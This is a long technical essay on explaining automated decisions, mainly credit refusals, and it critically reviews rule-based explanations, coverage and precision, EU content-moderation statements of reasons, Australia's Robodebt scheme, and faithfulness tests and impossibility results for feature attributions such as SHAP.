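Decision sets make predictions themselves, so Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec check each rule against the true outcome, such as the disease a patient had. A rule that explains another system needs to be compared with that system's decisions instead. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) describes this comparison for rules extracted from neural networks that predict arm swelling after breast cancer treatment. A rule's fidelity is s′/s, where s is the number of cases that meet the rule's conditions and s′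 is the number of those cases on which the model agrees with the rule. The two comparisons can give very different results. For example, a rule that predicted default perfectly would be a poor explanation of the decisions of a lender that refuses applicants who would have repaid.

The small lender's model has 16 possible profiles and refuses three of them: {H, U, D}, {H, U, I} and {H, U, D, I}. If all 16 are equally common, its possible refusal rules compare as follows.

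| Refuse if the applicant has | Profiles covered | Profiles refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything or nothing | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| U | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| H and U | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| H, U and D | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| H, U, D and I | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| D and I | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The first five rows show the trade-off between coverage and precision. Each added condition narrows the rule, and precision rises until it reaches 100%. After that, adding another condition reduces coverage without improving precision.

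The last row shows that an attribution can be a very poor source of rules. The lender approves three of the four profiles that contain both delinquency and inquiries. But a letter listing the "top two reasons" for the applicant's score would name those two factors, and she could reasonably infer that the lender refuses people with both.

### Anchors and sufficient rules

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents the best-known method for finding a rule for a single decision. An anchor is a rule that fits the case and keeps the model's output almost always the same when the other inputs vary. The program begins with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time. It tests each candidate rule by holding the rule's conditions fixed, filling in the other inputs from a chosen distribution, and running the model on the results. It looks for the rule with the largest coverage among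 those that reach a required precision, which was 95% in the paper's experiments.

Coverage at that precision depends heavily on the model. For a logistic regression that predicted bad loans, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the average anchor had a precision of 99.7% and covered 28.6% of test cases. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, precision was 93.4% and coverage only 1.1%. Anchors also need more conditions near the decision boundary. In one example, the predicted probability of a high salary was 0.57, and the anchor needed nine conditions drawn from the person's twelve attributes. Applicants who are narrowly refused are therefore likely to get the longest and narrowest rules, although they have the most reason to ask what decided the outcome.

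Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that a rule copying every attribute of the case is always a valid anchor, though of little use. An organisation could therefore reach 100% rule availability by giving each applicant a rule that lists everything in her file. These rules would have perfect precision for any model that gives identical inputs identical outputs.

A rule that almost always holds can still misdescribe the model. Suppose that of every 100 applicants with a short history and high utilisation, 96 also have a delinquency or many inquiries. The rule "refuse if H and U" then has a precision of 96%, and the search would select it over {H, U, D} because it covers more people. But the lender approved the other four, who had only those two defects, so the model does not follow that rule. Precision also depends on who applies. If the lender starts to attract people with cleaner records,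 the rule's precision could fall below 95% even though the model has not changed.

*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) sets a stricter standard for a rule given in answer to "why this prediction?" The rule must be logically correct, meaning that no possible values of the other inputs would change the output, and irreducible, meaning that no condition can be removed without losing that guarantee. The small lender's two rules without exceptions, {H, U, D} and {H, U, I}, both meet this standard. Each contains H and U, the defects with the largest shares of the refusal.

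A sufficient rule is a strong result about the model. A random list or an empty phrase cannot meet the standard, though a useless rule can when the input itself is uninformative, as in "refuse if the score is above 6". However, a sufficient rule doesn't tell the applicant what to change. If she clears the delinquency, {H, U, D} no longer applies, but the lender would still refuse her under {H, U, I}.

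### Cases without a rule

A rule set that contained only {H, U, D} would cover two of the three refused profiles, but it could cover a much smaller share of the refused applicants. In the month when the model refused 160 applicants, 130 of them might have had H, U and I without a delinquency. The rule would then cover only the other 30, or 19%.

Rule sets assign a default label to the remaining cases, which no rule fits. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) measured how many cases the rules cover on twelve datasets. Decision sets covered 35% of test cases on average, and rules from RIPPER, a method from 1995, covered 31%. On a dataset about bank customers, the decision set was right 89% of the time, although its rules covered only 10% of the cases. The rest received the default label, with no rule to explain the decision.

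Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec had reported that the default or a tie-break decided a much smaller share of cases, between 14% and 22%. The datasets differ, but part of the gap probably comes from tuning. Lakkaraju and colleagues searched for settings that left at most 15% of cases uncovered, while Antony and colleagues drew the settings from broad ranges. To that extent, the developer chooses the coverage. Two algorithms that Antony and colleagues designed to maximise coverage reached 97% and 91%, with slightly better accuracy and about seven rules each, so a set of rules can partly avoid the trade-off that applies to a single rule.

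Developers can also guarantee full coverage by adding rules. Umbrico and colleagues use an extraction method that generates one rule for each training case, then keeps a subset of the rules that covers every case. The resulting model has 301 rules, which they warn doctors and patients might not fully understand.

Overall coverage can hide which decisions lack a rule. The small lender could describe its model exactly with three approval rules and a default:

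- approve if the history is not short
- approve if utilisation is not high
- approve if there is neither a delinquency nor a run of inquiries
- otherwise refuse

The three rules cover 13 of the 16 profiles with perfect precision, but the model refuses none of those 13. Everyone it turns down falls under "otherwise". *Output Coverage*, a metric in DFKI's catalogue, can reveal this gap by measuring the share of possible outcomes that have at least one rule, which here would be one out of two. The same omission occurred in a medical test by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, where a competing method produced a decision list with no rule for two rare blood cancers.

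In this small case, the lender would still serve the refused applicant well by showing her the approval rules, because they correspond to her three counterfactual explanations. If there were 300 approval rules, showing her all of them would overwhelm her.

### A rule that covers everything

The easiest way to cover cases without a rule is to add one that always applies. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) studies rules that generalise about a model's explanations, in this case SHAP values for the words in film reviews. In one review the word "memorable" had a value of 0.48, which suggests the rule that words more positive than "memorable" have values between 0.48 and 1. That rule covers 1.6% of the words in the collection (not 1.6% of decisions) and is correct for only 3.1% of those words.

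Widening the range to run from −0.01 to 1 makes the rule correct about 90% of the time, but most words of any kind would now fit it. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a third measure, sharpness, which is roughly the chance that a value drawn at random from all the explanations would fall outside the predicted range. The wider range lowers sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%. They also describe a catch-all rule for every word the other rules miss, which raises coverage to 100%. If the catch-all allows any value, it is never wrong, but its sharpness is close to zero.

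The rule "We refuse applicants who do not meet our lending criteria" is a catch-all. It covers every refusal and has no exceptions, so it scores perfectly on coverage and precision even though its condition only restates the outcome. To detect this, an auditor would have to apply something like the test of whether a person can tell if the condition is met by reading the applicant's file, without running the model.

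### Conflicting rules and idle conditions

Having several rules for a decision can be worse than having one. Suppose the lender also extracts the rule "approve if there is no delinquency", which is right for seven of the eight profiles it covers. An applicant with H, U and I but no delinquency fits both this rule and "refuse if H, U and I", so the lender could cite a rule for either decision.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva call this negative overlap in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025). They used a logic solver to search for any possible input that meets the conditions of two rules with different verdicts. In decision sets from Orange, a popular toolkit, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different verdicts overlapped. For Boomer, which builds large ensembles of rules, the figure was 99%. This is partly by design, since Boomer combines the verdicts of many weak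 rules, but it means no single rule explains a decision. Anchors conflicted much less often, in 0.25% to 9.4% of pairs depending on the model and dataset.

These figures are shares of pairs, and one conceivable input is enough for a pair to count, so 50% does not mean that half of all decisions have contradictory rules. Input overlap, a measure in DFKI's catalogue, is closer to an applicant's concern. It counts how often several rules cover the same case and can distinguish rules that agree from rules that don't.

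Decision trees avoid the conflict because each case follows exactly one path, but the paths can contain idle conditions, which could be removed without changing the tree's decisions. Siala and colleagues found idle conditions in 175 of 196 classification trees from the scikit-learn library, and the analysis of the other 21 ran out of time. On average, about a third of the conditions were idle. When trees optimised for accuracy and size had idle conditions, these made up only about 10% of the total.

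The small lender's model shows how an idle condition can make an explanation absurd. A tree might test for a short history (H), then high utilisation (U), then a delinquency (D), and test for many inquiries (I) only if there is no delinquency. An applicant with H, U and I would then be told that the lender refused her for a short history, high utilisation, *no delinquency* and many inquiries. This accurately records the tree's steps, but having no delinquency can't be a reason to refuse her, since a delinquency would only have made her position worse.

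### A top score for compliance

Despite these weaknesses, rules have a reputation as the explanation that regulators want. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, appear to confirm it. They rate five families of explanation methods for a bank's card fraud system and give rule extraction 5.00 out of 5 for compliance, ahead of SHAP at 3.91 and counterfactuals at 2.76. The formula is

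$$C = 0.6 \times \text{auditability} + 0.4 \times \text{traceability}$$

Rule extraction gets 5.00 because both of its inputs are 5. Mestre and colleagues assigned these ratings from the literature and expert judgement. They call the ratings heuristic and say that formal studies have yet to settle the weights. No auditor examined a set of extracted rules, and the researchers did not measure a deployed system. Their report introduces the fraud model as one that a European retail bank operates, but its limitations section describes a "representative system profile".

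A second step makes the top score easier to reach. Because the software blocks payments without prior human approval, the framework multiplies compliance scores by 1.15 and caps them at 5. With an auditability rating of 4, the compliance score would have been 4.4 before the multiplier and still 5.00 after it.

More seriously, the compliance score does not measure whether the rules match the model. In the profile's figures, fraud makes up 0.08% of 4.2 million daily transactions, the model catches 83% of it, and 71% of the model's alerts are correct. The model would therefore flag about 3,900 transactions a day, or just under 0.1%. An extracted tree with the single rule "let every payment through" would cover all transactions and agree with the model on 99.9% of them. It would describe none of the flagged payments correctly, yet it would still receive the family's 5.00 for compliance. Precision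 for extracted rules is informative only if the organisation reports it separately for refusals or blocks.

Mestre and colleagues do not recommend relying on rules alone. They rate rule extraction poorly for helping users act, and suggest extracting rules weekly for audit documents and using other methods for individual payments. This division is sensible, but the 5.00 is an opinion about where rules belong, not evidence that they work there.

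### Citing a ground: content moderation in the EU

The largest public collection of cited grounds comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 17 requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content or account to send a statement of reasons, including the legal or contractual ground and an explanation of why the content falls under it. Online platforms also submit their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023 (*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, 2025). *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) lists the form's fields, which include separate ones for the type of ground and its explanation. Rule availability, in the sense of a citable ground, should therefore be close to 100% by law.

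*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate by Kaushal and colleagues that more than 99.8% of platforms' statements of reasons invoke the provider's terms and conditions instead of a law. It also cites a study in which nearly half of the platforms examined supplied nothing meaningful beyond the mandatory category. Article 17 requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but no official benchmark defines how specific that is.

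The category may be uninformative. Each statement must have one of 17 categories, of which 14 cover a particular subject, such as protection of minors or animal welfare, and three are catch-alls. Ranucci and colleagues observe that the catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" has sub-labels for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with the specific categories. A post that breaks a platform's terms can fit both this catch-all and a specific category, and nothing in the form encourages the platform to choose the more informative one. The ground and the category are separate fields, so a platform can cite its terms as the ground and still choose a specific category. Ranucci and colleagues conflate the two at one point, when they treat the 99.8% as the share of statements that use the catch-all.

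They also used a language model to sort passages from 447 policy documents of 31 services into the categories, and 21.4% of its assignments went to that catch-all. This figure deserves little weight because only 12% of the model's catch-all assignments in a hand-checked sample matched the human reader's, and there was only one reader. The overlap in the official form is better evidence, since anyone can verify it by reading the list.

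*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them (72%), no free text said why the item fell under the rule. A stricter reading, adopted during the coding, raised this to 24 (96%), which shows how much the result depends on what one accepts as an explanation. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it. Neither percentage is an estimate for the whole database, because taking one statement per platform gives a small marketplace the same weight as TikTok. On either count, most of the statements cited a ground without connecting it to the item.

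The database copy may contain less information than the notice the user received. Brandes finds that the public form has no field for explaining how to challenge a decision, although Article 17 requires platforms to tell users about redress. The missing explanations could also appear in some users' notices, but researchers and regulators who rely on the database would still not see them.

Checking that the fields are filled in does not solve the problem. Brandes separates four properties of a decision record: whether it has the required form, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. Software can check only the first. To test a record format he had designed, he introduced one defect at a time into three invented records, producing 164 faulty versions. The validator rejected every version with a required field deleted and accepted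 all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all blank, so a platform that pasted "violates our terms" into every statement would pass such a check too.

### A clear rule that was unlawful: Robodebt

Unlike the vague DSA statements, Australia's Robodebt scheme followed a precise rule. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to look for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported with annual totals from the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient didn't supply payslips or similar records, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the averages.

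By law, a person's entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Suppose a man has no income for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. He earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under the averaging rule, he appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and reported none of it, so the software produces a debt that he does not owe.

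Deanna Amato brought a case over her student benefits, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish her debt. The following year it promised to refund about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts. A royal commission also found the scheme unlawful in 2023.

Robodebt's rule would score very well on every measure in this section. The software used the rule to make its decisions, so the rule's precision was 100%. It covered every debt calculated by averaging, it fits in a sentence, and anyone with the tax record could apply it by hand. These measures don't assess whether the government was entitled to use the rule.

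Being able to state the rule did make the error provable, because a lawyer could compare the averaging with the statute and see that they used different periods. Brandes notes that where an Australian law requires written reasons, under the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 those reasons must set out findings on the material facts and refer to the evidence for them. Such reasons would have needed a finding about income in each fortnight, and an annual total is not evidence for that finding.

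## Whether the explanation matches the model: faithfulness

Robodebt's rule was at least the rule that the software applied. A feature attribution, or a list of reasons that a program picks after the decision, may not match how the model reached that decision, so someone has to check its faithfulness. For US credit refusals, faithfulness is close to a legal duty. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the CFPB's official interpretation requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

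### Faithful, plausible and accurate

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model actually does, and plausible if it seems right to a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* contrasts what the model does with what a human would do given the same input. Suppose a model refuses a loan applicant because of her postcode. Most loan officers would accept an explanation that blames a missed payment, but it would be false. A faithful explanation would name the postcode, which would be alarming. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls it circular to judge attributions by expert opinion or by agreement between methods, because this rewards methods for agreeing with each other, whether or not they are right.

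Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. If a model refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, a faithful explanation describes how the model made that mistake. Katakam notes that when a model is wrong, a large attribution to a meaningless input may be correct, since the model may have used that input to reach its answer. A developer looking for the fault would want to see that attribution.

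### Three formulas

Most tests of faithfulness alter the applicant's record and watch how the score responds. Let s(x) be the score for record x, with higher values favouring refusal, and let R be the set of inputs that the explanation names. Two of the best-known tests, which DeYoung and colleagues designed for text, are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

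Here $x^{\setminus R}$ is the record without the named inputs, and $x^{R}$ is the record with only those inputs. Removing inputs means deleting words from a text, or replacing the applicant's values in a credit record with those of the reference.

Comprehensiveness tests whether the model's score depends on the named inputs, so a large fall when they are removed is good. Sufficiency tests whether the named inputs can support the score on their own, so a small fall when only those inputs are kept is good. The sufficiency metric measures the size of that fall, so, confusingly, a lower value is better.

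Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, tests the numbers in an attribution φ:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

The tester makes a random change to the record and uses the attribution to predict how far the score will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

The small lender's applicant has a short history (H), high utilisation (U), a delinquency (D) and many inquiries (I), and scores 9.5. Suppose the tester removes one of these defects at a time, each equally often.

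| | H | U | D | I | Sum | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in the score | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 2.00 |
| Total divided equally | 2.375 | 2.375 | 2.375 | 2.375 | 9.5 | 1.42 |

The uninformative equal division scores better than the exact Shapley values. It also scores better for the other two profiles that the model refuses, if the program divides each total among the defects present. This is because removing either H or U eliminates all 4 points of their joint effect, while the Shapley values credit each with only half. If the tester removes every possible combination of defects equally often, the Shapley values move ahead, but only by 2.1 to 2.3. A low infidelity score therefore shows little until the tester specifies which changes to the record matter and how a worthless attribution scores on them.

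Correlation can be a harsher measure. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the Faithfulness Estimate, which also perturbs inputs and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between the applicant's Shapley values and the four actual falls is −0.75. On such a scale, the explanation would count as nearly backwards, because larger Shapley values tend to go with smaller falls.

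### Opposite rankings of the same notices

Now suppose the lender's letter names only two reasons. H and U are interchangeable in the model, so there are four kinds of letter to compare.

| Reasons named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and D | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| H and I | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| D and I | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
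| H and U | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

Removing {H, D} lowers the score by 7 and removing {D, I} lowers it by 5.5, so {H, D} is the more faithful notice by comprehensiveness. Keeping only {H, D} leaves a score of 3, while keeping only {D, I} leaves 5.5, so {D, I} is the more faithful notice by sufficiency. The ranking reverses because removing a short history also removes all 4 points from its interaction with high utilisation, while keeping a short history without high utilisation keeps none of them.

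Neither test distinguishes between the notices if it measures the decision instead of the score. The lender refuses scores above 6, and removing any two defects brings the applicant's score below 6, as does keeping any two and removing the rest.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also conflict with the other two tests. They construct a score on four inputs and three attributions of the same output, and each test ranks a different attribution first. An organisation that ran all three tests could report whichever result made its explanations look best.

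### One requirement, incompletely specified

Shanklin and colleagues offer an account of why the tests disagree. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate.
2. An attribution or a list of reasons does not settle what it claims. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the score depends on those two defects, or that they are enough to support it. A list of numbers could be a forecast of score changes, a ranking, or a way of picking the top few inputs.
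3. The existing tests share a standard of accuracy, which is the model's scores on the applicant's record and on altered versions of it. They differ in the claim they check against that standard.
4. If researchers held rival concepts of faithfulness, they would disagree about the standard itself. If the tests were imperfect measurements of one quantity, they would differ only by measurement error. Neither is the case, because each test defines a different quantity exactly.
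5. Faithfulness is therefore a single requirement that its general definition leaves incomplete, and the use of the explanation has to complete it.

To show where the gaps are, they write each test in the same form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

To test an explanation e, the tester must choose the comparisons (ν, the altered records), the assessment (ℓ, which responses count in the explanation's favour) and the aggregation (𝒜, how to combine the results). Eight published tests have been rewritten in this form.

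| Test | Altered records | Response that counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The attribution predicts the change closely | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of inputs replaced, all groups the same size | The score falls further when the group has a larger total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named inputs removed | The score falls | One comparison |
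| Area over the perturbation curve | Highest-ranked inputs disturbed, in growing numbers | The score falls quickly | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to the highest-ranked inputs | The score moves in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only named inputs kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Highest-ranked inputs restored to a blurred image | The score recovers quickly | Mean |
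| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to all the other inputs | The score barely moves | Mean |

The table supports premise 3 less strongly than it seems to. The functional admits only tests that use the model's scores at the original record and at altered ones, so a shared standard was bound to appear. It excludes tests that retrain the model and tests of whether the model's internal steps pass through the named inputs. Someone who insists on the second kind of test holds the sort of rival concept that premise 4 rules out. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to tests of attributions and selected inputs for prediction models. Premises 1 and 2 do not rely on the functional, and they are hard to deny after seeing the two-reason letters change places.

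### How Wells Fargo researchers would choose the reasons

Shanklin and colleagues try out their account on the procedure for refusal letters that Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed, for which the bank later filed a patent application. The lender first groups related inputs into factors that it can state as reasons, such as one factor for several measures of credit history. It then calculates the difference in log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds) between the applicant and an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide that difference among the factors. The letter lists the factors with the largest shares.

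Nair and colleagues did not present this as a test of faithfulness, but choosing reasons by a ranking implies a view of which notice is the most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues recover that view. Take a notice N with k reasons, from m factors in all. The tester draws a group of factors D, replaces them with their reference values, and records two things: how far the score falls, and what fraction of the notice's reasons were in the group. The notice's score is the correlation between them:

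$$\text{Faith}(N) = \operatorname{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right), \qquad \Pr(D) \propto \frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

This correlation provably ranks all notices of the same length exactly as their average Shapley value does. For the small lender's four defects, the tester draws each single defect and each group of three with probability 1/11, and each pair with probability 1/22. The notice {D, I} then scores 0.69, {H, D} 0.60, {H, I} 0.51 and {H, U} 0.43. The procedure would therefore send the applicant a letter about her delinquency and inquiries.

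Is that ranking the right one for a refusal letter? Shanklin and colleagues consider the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. All three favour a reference close to the lender's standard for approval, which the procedure permits, although the illustration by Nair and colleagues uses a more favourable profile. (The choice of reference also affects how far explanations agree, which is a matter of stability.)

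The weighting of joint effects is harder to justify. Dividing the 4 points between H and U avoids counting them twice, which is a good reason if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score. The regulations do not define the term that way. They allow a lender to omit how a factor counted against the applicant, and they do not specify how joint effects should affect the order. One purpose of the letter is to help people find errors and shortcomings in their records. This purpose counts against the ranking, because correcting either H or U alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either defect the letter names.

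Ranking factors by their individual effects would not always solve the problem. Suppose a model adds a penalty if at least one of two defects is present. For an applicant with both, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so each has an individual effect of zero and the letter would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and recommend reporting the chosen specification and its justification.

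That is a reasonable but weak demand. With some ingenuity, an organisation could find a respectable purpose to justify almost any of the eight tests, so the justification is worth much more if the organisation commits to it before computing the results.

### Perhaps the tests are just unreliable

Other researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who judged some of these metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is always "a sensible design goal" for graph neural networks, which are models of linked data. Finally, Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychometrics and found that metrics for image explanations do not all measure the same thing.

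Some of these problems arise because removing an input can create a record unlike any in the model's training data. If a tester replaces the length of an applicant's credit history with the reference value of twenty years but leaves her oldest account at eight months, the record describes an impossible applicant, and the model's score may be close to arbitrary.

Shanklin and colleagues reply that reliability comes second, because a procedure can measure a quantity consistently without it being the quantity one needs. The small lender's case supports this. Its model has 16 possible profiles, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank {H, D} and {D, I} in opposite orders. Anyone with access can score every profile exactly, so measurement error cannot explain the reversal. But the reply does not justify using an unreliable metric, and a lender with forty correlated inputs has to deal with both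 unreliability and the choice of quantity.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Some limits apply no matter how carefully one chooses the test. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference from the reference. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

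The difficulty arises even in a model with one input. Suppose the reference person uses 20% of her available credit and scores 0, while the applicant uses 60% and scores 3. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the scores, which is 3. The attribution is therefore the same whether the score rises steadily with utilisation or peaks at 50% and is already falling at 60%, even though in the second case borrowing slightly more would improve the applicant's score by lowering it.

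The theorem generalises this. A user looks at the attribution and guesses which of two ways the model behaves near the applicant, for example whether the score rises or falls as an input increases. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's success rates in the worst case under each behaviour. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves equality. The proof shows that for any attribution value and any local behaviour, some model has both, because the model's behaviour far from the applicant can be adjusted until the attributions add up as required. The theorem applies only when the input varies over a range, the reference lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of models is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks usually meet these conditions, but the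 small lender's model does not, because its inputs are yes-or-no.

A worst-case theorem does not rule out that attributions work well on ordinary models. For a simple family of polynomial models with random coefficients, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for the local effect between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular, including one on credit approvals. They tested whether attributions could be used to identify which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not dependably.

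These results concern the effects of small changes to the inputs, whereas a Shapley value describes a difference from a reference. It can be exact and still mislead an applicant who reads "utilisation: +3" as advice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what to ask first and then querying the model directly. They calculate that, for a model with ten inputs and a known limit on how fast its output can change, about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% response to a 5% change with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A lender or an auditor could run those queries in an afternoon, but an applicant with only a letter could not.

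In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask what someone in the applicant's position can learn from an explanation. They start with all the models she considers possible and discard those that would have given her a different output. The explanation is informative if it rules out patterns of predictions on other cases that her output alone left possible. SHAP values and anchors (the rules from the previous section) are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but both are if she knows the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals become informative once she knows a limit on how quickly the score can change.

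This is the most constructive answer so far to the impossibility results, because it identifies something an organisation could disclose. A SHAP list accompanied by a verified limit on the model's complexity supports conclusions that the list alone does not. The result is of limited use, though, because people mostly want explanations for models that are not simple.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When two inputs are strongly correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio often are, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then differ between the models, so no ranking can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. Their remedy is to average over many retrained models and report ties. The theorem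 is about rankings of overall importance, so a letter that explains one refusal by one model can still be faithful to that model.

### Irrelevant inputs with the higher score

Huang and Marques-Silva found in 2023 that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has only two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1. Otherwise, the output is −0.5 when the second input is 0 and 1.5 when the second input is 1.

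When both inputs are 1, the first input alone fixes the output, so changing the second would make no difference. With all four combinations equally common, the expected output is 0.75. Learning the first input raises it by 0.25, to 1. If the second input is already known, the expected output is 1.25, and learning the first lowers it by 0.25. The two effects cancel, so the first input gets a SHAP value of 0, while the second gets 0.25.

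Létoffé and colleagues call an input relevant if it belongs to some irreducible set of inputs that guarantees the output, the same standard that sufficient rules had to meet. By that definition, the SHAP values reverse the relevant and irrelevant inputs. Létoffé and colleagues also give examples with continuous inputs and smoothly changing outputs, so the problem extends beyond toy tables.

A defender of SHAP can answer that the second input does matter to this model, though not in this case. Across all four combinations, the average output is higher when that input is 1, and the value of 0.25 correctly reflects this. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), SHAP's interventional variant, which fills in the missing inputs independently of the known ones, also gives zero to an input that never changes any prediction. The observational variant, which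 fills them in with values typical of people who share the known ones, doesn't guarantee this, so an unused postcode could receive credit because it is correlated with income.

The critics have since narrowed their complaint. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) faults the function that assigns a worth to each group of inputs, not Shapley's method of averaging. The replacement function assigns a group 1 if fixing its values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the two-input example, the corrected Shapley values are 1 and 0. For the small lender's applicant, they are 5/12 each for H and U and 1/12 each for D and I, the same division of the refusal as in the first worked example. The two calculations agree because a defect can never improve anyone's score.

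Létoffé and colleagues compared ordinary SHAP rankings with the corrected ones on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation", which overstates their results. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few inputs, the average overlap was 0.84 for an iris dataset, 0.37 for an income dataset, and 0 for the digits. Overlap was generally higher for simple models. Low overlap shows only that the two definitions of importance differ in practice. A lender still has to decide which definition its letters should use.

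### A benchmark that no method wins

Katakam, of the personal finance company Credit Karma, compared five attribution methods on five tabular datasets. Three were synthetic, so he could calculate the correct attributions from the formulas that generated the data. Each of these had 20 inputs, of which only five or six mattered. The other two datasets were real, one on incomes and one on credit card defaults.

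| | Rank correlation with the true attribution: linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions | Real data, incomes (low is good) | Real data, card defaults (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
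| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, takes the model's local slope and filters out directions in which the model rarely responds across the training data. It has the highest rank correlation on all three synthetic datasets, but comes last on the income data and third on the card default data. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, nearly matches AGOP-IxG on the linear task, is by far the worst on the interaction task, and is the best on the card default data.

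On the nonlinear tasks, even the leading methods ranked only about half of the inputs that mattered in their top five or six, compared with the 25% to 30% that guessing would find.

The synthetic results have a weakness because their "true" attributions come from the formula behind the data, while a faithful explanation has to match the trained network. On both nonlinear tasks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on training data whose labels contained random noise, so they had memorised some of that noise and may respond to inputs that the formula ignores. Katakam excludes the cases the networks got wrong, which helps, but a network can be right and still use a meaningless input. A method that filters out unusual responses will look good on this benchmark even where it removes responses the network really has.

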